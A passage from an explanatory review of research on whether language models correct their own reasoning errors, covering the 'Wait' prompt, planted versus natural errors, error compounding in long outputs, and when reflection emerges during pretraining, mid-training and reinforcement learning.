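When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, the mean blind spot fell by 89.3 percent, from 64.5 percent to about 7 percent. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on school arithmetic from 18.3 percent to about 61 percent, compared with 79.6 percent for "Wait".

The Qwen3 models can run with or without a long chain of thought, using the same weights. Without it, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7 percent on errors in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8 percent, about the same as the 84.3 percent it reached with the long chain of thought. This is good evidence that the ability to correct errors is latent in these models, since one added word was enough to trigger it with no change to the weights.

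The result with "Wait" is weaker evidence of intrinsic self-correction, because the experimenter supplied the word, and only after wrong solutions. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results give something like a fix rate (how often a model corrects wrong answers) but no break rate (how often it changes right answers to wrong ones). The break rate matters because chatbots gave up many right answers when Laban and colleagues challenged them. The missing experiment would add "Wait" to both right and wrong solutions and measure the net change in accuracy.

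*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) draws a related distinction from tests of four smaller models. Inserting expressions of uncertainty steered the models away from wrong paths, but the models were poor at monitoring their own writing to detect when they needed a second attempt. Even when given the error's location, they solved fewer than 40 percent of the problems.

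The effect of "Wait" also doesn't show that the ability is untrained, since the word often comes before a change of mind in ordinary text. Tsui suggests much the same explanation.

### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use for instruction tuning, from which models learn to give polished answers. In five common collections of these examples, the median response contained no correction words like "wait" or "hold on", and the 95th percentile was 1. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, which include changes of course, the medians were 30 and 170.

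To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. The blind spot shrank by 76 percent on average. Accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent when the error was in the model's own turn, but fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent when it was in the user's message. That fall also lowers the measured blind spot, but it is much too small to explain the improvement. Over 98 percent of the examples were not about mathematics, so they probably taught the model a habit of reconsidering rather than arithmetic.

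This makes training data a cause of the blind spot in at least one model, but it doesn't show that the model had an untrained ability to correct itself that instruction tuning then suppressed. Testing that would require giving the model the same errors before and after instruction tuning. Jia and Mu tried such a comparison with Gemma 2 9B, but the base model produced properly structured reasoning at most 22 percent of the time, so they couldn't draw a conclusion.

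Tsui also computed a steering vector for the speaker's role in two models by averaging the difference between the two conditions. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards the "user" side raised its accuracy on school arithmetic from 1.9 to 31.4 percent, while a random vector of the same size raised it only to 2.8 percent. Adding "Wait" hardly moved either model towards the "user" side, so the word seems to work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) instead offers a mathematical theory based on how attention carries errors forward.

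### The same claim under another label

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely whether a model's correction of an error depends on who states it. The researchers inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's reasoning and kept the tasks on which the model failed to point it out. They then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions, the model also saw the claim repeated verbatim as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in its memory. A judge model decided whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

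Nine models took part, in 12 combinations of model and task with 30 problems each. These are some of the explicit-correction rates, in percent:

| Model and task | Claim only in own reasoning | Also as user's message | Also as calculator output | Also as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
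| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label produced a significant increase, and the best label in each added 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the model already flagged most of the claims. In a smaller check, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the claim every time in every condition.

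Chen and colleagues tested whether repetition alone draws attention to a claim by repeating it inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning. This raised the rate at which Qwen flagged false claims only from 16.7 to 23.3 percent, compared with 70 percent for the memory label. General warnings didn't help much either. When told that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, Qwen flagged none of the false claims.

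The label's wording seems to matter more than the role. The rate was 33.3 percent when the claim appeared in plain brackets with no role. It was 30 percent when the claim appeared in a system message, which normally carries a developer's instructions, with a nonsense word as the label instead of "memory". The label "retrieved" did nearly as well as "memory", at 63.3 percent. For this model at least, changing the speaker was not enough; the label also had to suggest a source that could be wrong.

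When the false claim appeared only in their own reasoning, Qwen flagged it in 16.7 percent of the arithmetic cases and Llama in none, but they still gave the right final answer in 76.7 and 70 percent, often without mentioning the claim. None of the labels changed final accuracy significantly. With the memory label, Llama's explicit corrections rose to 86.7 percent while its right answers fell to 56.7 percent, but with only 30 problems that drop could be due to chance.

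Relabelling therefore made models more likely to point out the error, but the experiment doesn't show that it improved their answers. Pointing out errors is valuable when another program or a person relies on the intermediate steps. By the usual definition of self-correction, though, the models that didn't mention the error had mostly succeeded already. This may have been easy because the researchers added the false claim to error-free reasoning that the model could still use.

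Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to instruction tuning, which gives a model much practice in answering users and handling tool results but little in disputing its own earlier thoughts. When told to audit its reasoning, the model redoes the calculation instead of naming the wrong step. The explanation fits Tsui's fine-tuning result, but their study compared only finished models, so it didn't test the explanation.

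Another experiment supports the idea that the response to labels is learned, or at least easy to change. On problems Qwen had solved correctly, it adopted a false claim from its own reasoning about 83 percent of the time, but a false claim from an outside source at most 3.3 percent of the time. Adding one sentence that told it to trust its memory without checking raised the second rate to 70 percent. As with "Wait", the researchers didn't measure how often the model would reject a true claim under the same label.

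### Planted and natural mistakes

Models' natural errors often fall on problems they can't solve, whereas planted errors usually fall on problems they can. Tsui took errors that three models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent across the tests. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had corrected 89.5 and 65.2 percent, respectively, of planted errors in school arithmetic. Harder problems explain part of the difference, but the comparison shows why the 64.5 percent blind spot can't be an estimate of how often models overlook mistakes they could have fixed. Tsui warns against reading it that way.

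Reasoning models show a similar gap. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted an arithmetic error at the start of the chain of thought. On GSM8K, three models distilled from R1 carried the error to a wrong conclusion but then gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of all cases. They explicitly corrected the error in the chain of thought in less than 6 percent. Phan and colleagues see this as a hidden ability to detect errors.

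The models rarely recovered from errors they made themselves in ordinary runs. The 8-billion-parameter model's own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5 percent of GSM8K problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. The two larger models recovered in about one in fifteen and one in eleven such cases. Again, the natural errors were probably on harder problems. But recovery from planted errors can't support a general claim that models correct their own mistakes when most of that recovery disappears with natural errors.

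Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared planted and natural errors more closely in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models on multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku, with wrong steps planted in a fifth of the solutions. They followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They then tested the models on new planted errors and on natural errors from twin models trained only on correct solutions.

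Qwen2.5 recognised 94 percent of the planted errors in Sudoku but only 8 percent of the natural ones. Gemma 3 recognised 83 percent of the planted errors in multiplication and 20 percent of the natural ones. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 78 percent of the natural errors but corrected only 40 percent of them, compared with 99 percent of the planted ones. Sometimes a model flagged a mistake and then repeated the wrong step.

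The planted errors included the same mistakes the model made on its own. When Wu and colleagues sampled 10,000 planted errors at each of 100 points where a model had gone wrong in multiplication, the sample included the model's exact mistake at least 95 percent of the time. The planted errors differed from natural ones in where they occurred. A natural error appears where the model's own calculation tends to go wrong, so a second calculation is likely to go wrong in the same way. A planted error can appear where the model would almost certainly have written the right number, so it conflicts with what the model would have predicted.

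The twins trained only on correct solutions showed no self-correction, but this doesn't mean they lack an innate ability to correct themselves. The test counted only the exact words "Ah! I made a mistake", and training on correct solutions alone would not have taught the models to write them.

A more realistic test would plant mistakes that the model was likely to make, by choosing wrong continuations that it gives a high probability. Silver and colleagues proposed this for future work. They couldn't do it themselves because the online services they used to run the models didn't reveal the probabilities.

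## Whether errors build up in long outputs

If models can't reliably correct their mistakes, the mistakes should pile up as they write, and long texts should almost never come out right. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, began making this argument in talks in 2023. "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", says a slide from a Harvard talk by LeCun (2024). (An autoregressive model writes each token on the basis of the tokens before it.)

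### The argument for exponential decay

The slide shows all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers in one part of it. Each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside that part. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

By LeCun's formula, if each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 100-token output has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, the chance is 0.004 percent. LeCun concluded that only "a major redesign" could fix the problem.

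The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every token, whatever came before (independence), and that the model never recovers from an error. The independence assumption is explicit in an earlier version of the slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats whether the assumptions hold as an empirical question.

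The slide builds the second assumption into its definition of e, since a text that has left the set of correct answers can't return to it. But a model can sometimes correct a wrong step later in the text, so e is the rate of errors that the model never corrects, which may be far lower than its total error rate.

Even a small chance of recovering from errors keeps the share of texts on the right track from falling to zero as they get longer. Suppose a text on the right track leaves it with probability e at each token, and a text off the track returns with probability r. The share on the right track then settles at r/(e + r), the same formula that applies to repeated edits to code. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, about 91 percent of texts are on track after 100 tokens, and the share stays there however long they get. Theorists still sometimes assume that recovery is impossible. *Limits of Reliability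 and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that adding tokens never reduces a text's distance from a reference answer, so later tokens can't undo an error.

### Exposure bias and self-recovery

A language model trains on real text, but when it generates, it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Long before chatbots, many expected it to distort generated text more and more as the text grew longer.

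He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* by changing the text a model had to continue. They used four kinds of opening: real Wikipedia text, the model's own text, real text with its words shuffled, and words picked at random. If exposure bias is serious, a model should do much better after a real opening than after its own. They trained two base models, a 16-layer Transformer and a 3-layer LSTM (a kind of recurrent network), on Wikipedia articles.

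One of their measures scores the next 20 tokens by how many short word sequences they share with real articles (BLEU), and divides the score after a real opening by the score after another kind. A reversed version of BLEU measures variety. Another measure compares the model's next-word probabilities with the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for Wikipedia, so they let a large Transformer stand in for reality and trained a smaller one on its output. In the results below, all for Transformers, 1 means no loss compared with a real opening:

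| Opening and measure | 20 tokens | 60 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Model's own, variety | 1.002 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| Model's own, next-word error | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| Shuffled, BLEU | 1.059 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| Shuffled, next-word error | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

The models did only 1 or 2 percent worse when continuing their own text than when continuing real text. The loss in variety grew slightly with length, but the other losses didn't. Human raters gave continuations of 60-token openings 3.61 out of 5 for quality when the opening was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. The LSTM's results were similar on the automatic measures.

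Shuffled openings did more damage, but the damage shrank when He and colleagues let the Transformer write for longer before scoring its text. They called this "self-recovery" and suggested that it keeps exposure bias from building up. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, also gives a reason to expect little exposure bias in the first place. A model mostly writes what was common in its training data, which is also what it has learned to continue best.

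### A reply from imitation learning

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They used a result about machines that learn by copying an expert. If a model's average error per token on real text is ε, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies between Tε, if errors don't accumulate, and T²ε, if each error makes all the later ones worse. They had the smallest version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 openings of 50 tokens, each to at most 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia served as the expert. The total error grew "near-quadratically" with length.

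Errors built up far less than they would in the worst case. With plain sampling, the total error was 39 percent above the level expected with no accumulation, and it was 61 percent above when the model always chose the most likely token. In the worst case, the total error at these lengths would be hundreds of times the level expected with no accumulation. The curve has a quadratic shape, but accumulation adds less to the total than the ordinary errors do.

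The two papers are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, though their measures differ too much for a direct comparison. Arora and colleagues also followed longer texts and tried more ways of choosing tokens. When the program always chose the most likely token, GPT-2 got stuck in loops, in one case repeating that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December. More random sampling cut the excess error to 25 percent. The model's average error on real text was the same with every method, so how much error accumulated depended on how the program chose tokens as well as on what the model had learned.

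### A few decisive tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the idea that every token carries the same risk. Most tokens follow easily from the words around them. A few, such as a factual claim or a logical connective, depend on the wider context and can send the whole text the wrong way. If k of the n tokens are "key" tokens with error rate e_key, and the rest have a much lower rate e_non, then

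P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Everything depends on how k grows as the text gets longer. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and the other tokens are always right. The text is then correct 40 percent of the time. For a text ten times as long, the formula gives:

| Growth of key tokens | Key tokens in 10,000 | Probability correct |
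|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 285 | 5.7% |
| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 30% |
| No further growth | 90 | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues favour the last three rows. But their main measurement is that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable". A stable share corresponds to the first row, where the decay is slower but still exponential. Their conclusion also depends on errors on ordinary tokens becoming rare quickly enough not to add up over a long text.

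They also argue from the success of self-consistency that errors can't compound uniformly, since taking more samples would then only produce more failures. This doesn't follow, because if 37 percent of answers are right and the wrong ones differ from one another, the right answer is still the most common.

The paper is a proposal, which Arbuzov and colleagues call "a synthesis, not a derivation". Nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one task or fitted the curve to data. The formula also has no term for recovery, so an error on a key token is final, and the model goes on to write something fluent but wrong. If the proposal is right, long texts can be correct because they contain few key tokens, which would not be evidence for or against self-correction.

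### When past errors lead to new ones

Errors can also depend on each other in the opposite way, with one error making later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found this with a task that is easy at every step. They gave a model a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57.

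They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

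At 99 percent accuracy per step, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent it could complete 693 with the same chance, so small improvements per step can matter a lot on long tasks. But this calculation assumes constant accuracy, and the models' accuracy fell as the runs went on.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the decline came from the length of the conversation or from the errors in it. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

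Length affected larger models much less. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers' explanation is that a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of its context, which after many mistakes is another mistake. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in the context, including patterns of errors.

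Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as right if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the errors they counted were new mistakes, not old ones carried forward. A model that noticed a wrong total and restored the right one would also be marked wrong. Such corrections can hardly explain the decline, because without a chain of thought even the largest models couldn't add more than about six of these numbers in one reply, let alone recalculate 100 turns.

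*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for how errors make later errors more likely. If q is the chance of failure at a step when everything before it is right, and c is how strongly earlier errors raise that chance, the chance of failure at step t is roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q = 0.1 percent and c = 0.02, it reaches about 0.7 percent by step 100. The formula is only an aid to intuition. Its values aren't fitted to data, and it treats the effect of earlier errors as permanent.

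### Why reasoning models escaped

Qwen3 models running with a long chain of thought didn't show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The models may have escaped the influence of past errors by ignoring them rather than correcting them. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and the setup removed the chains of thought from earlier turns. An ordinary model also did better when the researchers showed it only the most recent turns, which supports this explanation.

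Telling Gemma 3 models to reason step by step was not enough to stop them from getting worse as errors in the history increased. This experiment is harder to interpret, because the researchers had to write the faulty reasoning for the model, and such reasoning can go wrong in many ways.

They also asked the models directly to correct themselves. On each turn, the model had to check its previous total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before adding the next number. Gemma 3 with a chain of thought was more accurate at first, but the checking used so many tokens that it ran out of space sooner and then did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Checking a long calculation requires another long calculation, which can fail in the same way.

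Reasoning models could still do very long calculations. In another test, from 2025, the model received all the words at once and had to give the total in a single reply. GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. If errors were independent and final, GPT-5's result would imply about one fatal error in 9,750 steps, which shows how small e can be in practice. Because the test scored only the final total, it doesn't show whether GPT-5 rarely made mistakes or made more and corrected them in its chain of thought.

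Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs by AI agents to see whether self-conditioning occurs outside this artificial task. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 percent on an online shopping task and 48 percent on simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates because it is often debatable whether a step was wrong. They also say that their results describe current models and are not inherent properties of Transformers, so training might change them.

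### Separating the skills in a long task

A single score for a long task may not show which skill is failing. Sinha and colleagues tested skills separately and found that models were almost perfect over many turns at looking up a number and at adding two numbers. The models found it harder to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and harder still when they also had to look up the numbers.

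*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several skills within the same runs. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records one at a time, without a chain of thought. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code and add two integers. If it had already seen the code, it had to report a duplicate instead of giving the code and the sum. All of its answers, including the wrong ones, stayed in its context.

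Over 20 runs, the counter was right at all 8,000 steps, and the error rate for copying the code and adding stayed fairly steady at around 0.4 percent per step. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse, with the risk of a first error rising from 0.19 percent per step in the first half of a run to 1.1 percent in the second.

Part of that rise came from the task getting harder. Duplicates of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier could appear only late in a run, and the model often missed them. When the original record was 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half of the runs and 4 of 100 in the second. But it also reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second. A rising error rate in a long output may therefore reflect harder steps or a fuller memory, as well as the influence of earlier errors.

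Serval then had the program add 10 to the number in one of the model's own lines, at some point after step 100. The jump was visible in the context, but the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs, and the counter was still exactly 10 too high between 16 and 20 steps later. When Serval put the true count before every message, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

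In one sense the model made no further errors, since it kept adding 1 correctly. It would have been perfect by Sinha's way of scoring a turn. The two assumptions behind the exponential argument are separate, because an error can be permanent without changing the accuracy of later steps.

The same thing often happened with the model's own mistakes. To cause them, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every message, which made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. A single reminder of the true count after the first failure kept the counter correct to the end in only 4 of those 15 runs. The counter never failed when a reminder came before every message, but neutral text of the same length did not prevent failures. The model could use the right number when somebody supplied it, which is extrinsic correction.

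These results come from one small family of models on one artificial task. The instructions also told the model to keep a count, so continuing from its last number was a reasonable way to follow them. Chain-of-thought reasoning might change the result, as it did for Sinha and colleagues.

### Fluent text and correct answers

The self-recovery that He et al. reported and Serval's persistent error can both come from a tendency to write likely continuations. After a string of random words, the most likely continuation is probably something like an ordinary sentence, so the model drifts back to normal prose. After a counter that reads 111, the most likely next number is 112, even if the true count is 102. The wrong number is still fluent, so a tendency toward fluent text doesn't lead the model to correct it.

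Recovering from an error is also easier in prose than in a running total, because an article can continue in many acceptable ways and the model can leave the damaged part behind. After one random opening, He and colleagues' Transformer wrote that a politician "had died that same day of mild cancer of the left foot". This has the structure of English, which is all that a test of fluency requires. He and colleagues point out that even a model that ignored the context when choosing each word would pass their tests for exposure bias. To correct a running total, a model has to use the earlier text, notice the error and work out the one right value.

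Self-recovery is plausibly innate. The models had no training as assistants, and Wikipedia articles rarely show writers correcting their own mistakes, so the models probably didn't learn it from examples. The LSTM also wrote reasonable text after damaged openings, so the ability isn't unique to Transformers. But the models never went back to remove a mistake, and the study gives no reason to think they would have recovered the correct answer on a task with only one.

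## Where self-correction appears during training

Most of the experiments so far tested finished models, so they can show whether a model corrects itself but not when it learned to. Developers train modern language models in stages, starting with pretraining on a huge collection of text. Many then add mid-training, a shorter period of next-token prediction on selected material such as mathematics and worked solutions. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning usually come last. Some developers release checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, which researchers can test separately.

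The question of when self-correction appears during training became prominent in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 models had begun to reflect on their reasoning during reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. If so, that stage would have produced the reflection.

### Forty checkpoints of OLMo-2

In April 2025, researchers at Essential AI argued in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* that reflection starts much earlier. They tested 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly documented family of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The earliest checkpoint had been trained on 38 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the total for the last checkpoint of the same size.

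Each checkpoint received a question and a faulty solution ending in "Wait," and had to continue the solution. To test "situational reflection", the researchers mostly used a stronger model to put an error into a correct solution, for example by changing a starting value or leaving out a step. To test "self-reflection", they used wrong solutions that the checkpoint had written itself. For this second test, they kept only the questions that every checkpoint of the same size had missed, so that all of those checkpoints received the same questions. This left between 68 and 140 questions from GSM8K, compared with 9,070 altered solutions.

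The table shows how many of the 40 checkpoints got at least one answer right, and how strongly accuracy correlated with the logarithm of training compute. GSM8K-Platinum is a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. In the two program tasks, the model has to give the input or output of a short Python function.

| Task | Outside errors: checkpoints with a success | Own errors: checkpoints with a success | Outside errors: correlation | Own errors: correlation |
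|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40 | 35 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Program inputs | 31 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Program outputs | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | 40 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Of the 240 combinations of task and checkpoint, 231 had at least one success with outside errors, and 154 had at least one with the model's own errors. The paper's headline correlation of 0.76 is the average for outside errors only. The average for the model's own errors, which matter more for self-correction, is 0.36.

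### What counted as reflection

A combination counted as showing self-correction if it produced even one right answer. A checkpoint with a 1 percent chance of getting each question right by luck would succeed at least once in 140 questions 76 percent of the time, and would almost certainly do so in 9,070 questions. The paper also reports some self-correction in 64.2 percent of "task attempts", but this figure is 154 divided by 240, so it is a share of combinations. The share of individual errors that the models corrected could be far lower.

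The researchers also defined reflection broadly, counting every recovery as "implicit reflection" even if the model never pointed out the error. On TriviaQA, a checkpoint that knew the answer and ignored the misleading text would count as having reflected. Accuracy would also rise with training compute even if models got no better at correction, because later checkpoints can solve more problems from scratch. The comparison needs a baseline in which each checkpoint tries the same questions without the faulty solutions.

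The explicit reflections are better evidence. On GSM8K with outside errors, right answers with an explicit objection became more common with compute (a correlation of 0.86), while right answers without one did not (0.01). A language model decided which responses contained an objection. Compared with human labels on three tasks, at least 95 percent of the responses it flagged contained one, but it missed 24 to 39 percent of the responses that contained one. Even the earliest 7-billion-parameter checkpoint wrote "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number" and started the problem again.

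When the errors were the models' own, the rate of explicit objections also rose with pretraining compute (average correlation 0.72), but accuracy rose much less. The choice of questions may exaggerate this gap, since even the best checkpoint of each size had first answered all of them incorrectly.

The experimenters supplied the word "Wait", so they also tried GSM8K-Platinum without it. Later checkpoints still recovered from outside errors more often than earlier ones, so the trend doesn't depend on the word. At the other extreme, they added "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with plain "Wait" fell between the two, and roughly followed

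accuracy with "Wait" = e · B + (1 − e) · A

Here e is the share of responses in which the model objects explicitly, B is its accuracy when the text includes an admission of a mistake, and A is its accuracy at silent recovery with nothing added. If e were 40 percent, B 50 percent and A 10 percent, accuracy would be 26 percent. On this account, "Wait" helps only when the model follows it with an objection, and the model then performs about as well as if someone had told it there was a mistake.

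Without such a prompt, the checkpoints assigned a higher probability to the wrong final answer than to the right one after faulty reasoning. The gap shrank during pretraining and almost vanished at some checkpoints of the largest model, but it never reversed.

Spontaneous reflection is rarer still. In *From Emergence to Control*, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected on 0.6 percent of MATH500 problems, or about three in 500. When the researchers gave it the opening of a reasoning model's solution, up to the point where that model had written "wait", the rate rose to 18.6 percent. They conclude that the base model has a hidden capacity for reflection. But the opening is also written in a style in which people and machines often reconsider, and a model trained to continue text should pick that up. Both rates measure how often the model reflected, whether or not it corrected a mistake.

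### Where "Wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, published in October, followed the word "wait" itself through the training of many open models. They sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems at each stage and counted how often the word appeared. OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, has the most complete record. These are the results for its 7-billion-parameter version:

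| Stage | Problems solved | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After reinforcement learning | 84.9% | 12.7 |

The word became about 100 times as common during mid-training, before any reinforcement learning. OLMo-3's mid-training data included chains of thought from reasoning models, which use the word very often. Reinforcement learning then multiplied the rate by about two and a half. The pretraining figure is hard to interpret because a model that solves one problem in a thousand may not write anything coherent enough to reconsider. The reinforcement learning figure also depends on how the researchers sampled. At a lower temperature, the final model wrote the word 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the base model.

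Reinforcement learning rarely produced the habit in models that began without it. Kou and colleagues examined 18 cases in which developers or the team itself had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, went from solving 10.8 percent of the problems to 91.4 percent, though the starting figure is low partly because of the prompt format. It wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 base models that lacked the word began to use it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

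Reinforcement learning can even remove the habit of writing "Wait". The team fine-tuned a small base model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", which raised the word's frequency to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word no longer appeared in a sample of three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent. A run with a higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so the disappearance wasn't only a side effect of rewarding shorter answers.

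Kou and colleagues acknowledge that writing "wait" isn't the same as reconsidering, which a model can do without using the word, so they also tested whether the model writes it in response to errors. They gave OLMo-3 the start of a correct solution, or the same text with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. In the base model, it followed 47.1 percent of the errors and 19.9 percent of the correct steps. After reinforcement learning, these figures rose to 73.7 and 25.4 percent. The model had become better at telling errors from correct steps, but it also raised more false alarms.

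Another test measured how "Wait" affects correct steps, one of the gaps in the work on "Wait" and the blind spot. When "Wait" was inserted after a correct step, the base model revised the step 11.7 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent after the neutral word "Next". After reinforcement learning, the figures were 20.8 and 5.5 percent. At most 0.4 percent of the revisions replaced a right value with a wrong one, so "Wait" mostly just added text. One weakness is that a language model judged these revisions. In a separate check of 60 sentences, ratings from one of the team's two judges showed a decline in revisions where human experts saw an increase.

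### Early is not the same as untaught

The two studies of where reflection comes from both found that it can appear before reinforcement learning. This finding doesn't explain what causes it. Since ordinary text contains people changing their minds, a model can learn during pretraining to write an objection after "wait", just as it learns to write a name after "Dear".

Reinforcement learning can then make self-correction more common. The model samples many answers, and training raises the probability of those that receive a reward. A behaviour that never appears in the samples can't be reinforced. If it appears with probability p per answer, the chance that it appears at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.6 percent, 1,000 answers would contain about six examples, and the chance of at least one is 99.8 percent. At one in a million, the chance is 0.1 percent. Reinforcement learning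 can therefore increase self-correction even if it is rare after pretraining, as long as it appears in the samples and helps the model get rewarded answers.

Mid-training makes it harder to assume that a "base model" hasn't learned from other models. OLMo-3's base model was trained on the output of reasoning models before it was trained as an assistant, and Kou and colleagues found that all four Qwen3.5 base models they tested also write "wait" often. If a recent base model corrects itself, it may therefore have learned to do so from other models' output. The OLMo-2 checkpoints are less likely to have this problem because they predate that model's mid-training, and even its finished 7-billion-parameter base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. The Essential AI researchers were surprised that ordinary web text produced so much explicit reflection, and did not determine which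 parts of the text had taught it.

### Pretraining with and without mistakes

To find out whether examples of correction matter, researchers have to control all the training text. Ye and colleagues did this with program-generated, school-style word problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and in the solution these quantities are calculated in a valid order. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts), which keeps the calculations easy. The usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity before finding the values it depends on.

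One set of models trained only on flawless solutions. For the others, the program inserted a premature quantity before some steps, followed by a special token meaning "go back", and then the right step. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those that saw mistakes saw fewer problems. None had seen a training problem with more than 15 operations. These are their accuracies, in percent, on problems with 23 operations:

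| Chance of a mistake before each step | Question at the end of the problem | Question at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 78.3 |
| 5% | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 81.7 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 88.3 |
| 40% | 90.6 | 90.2 |
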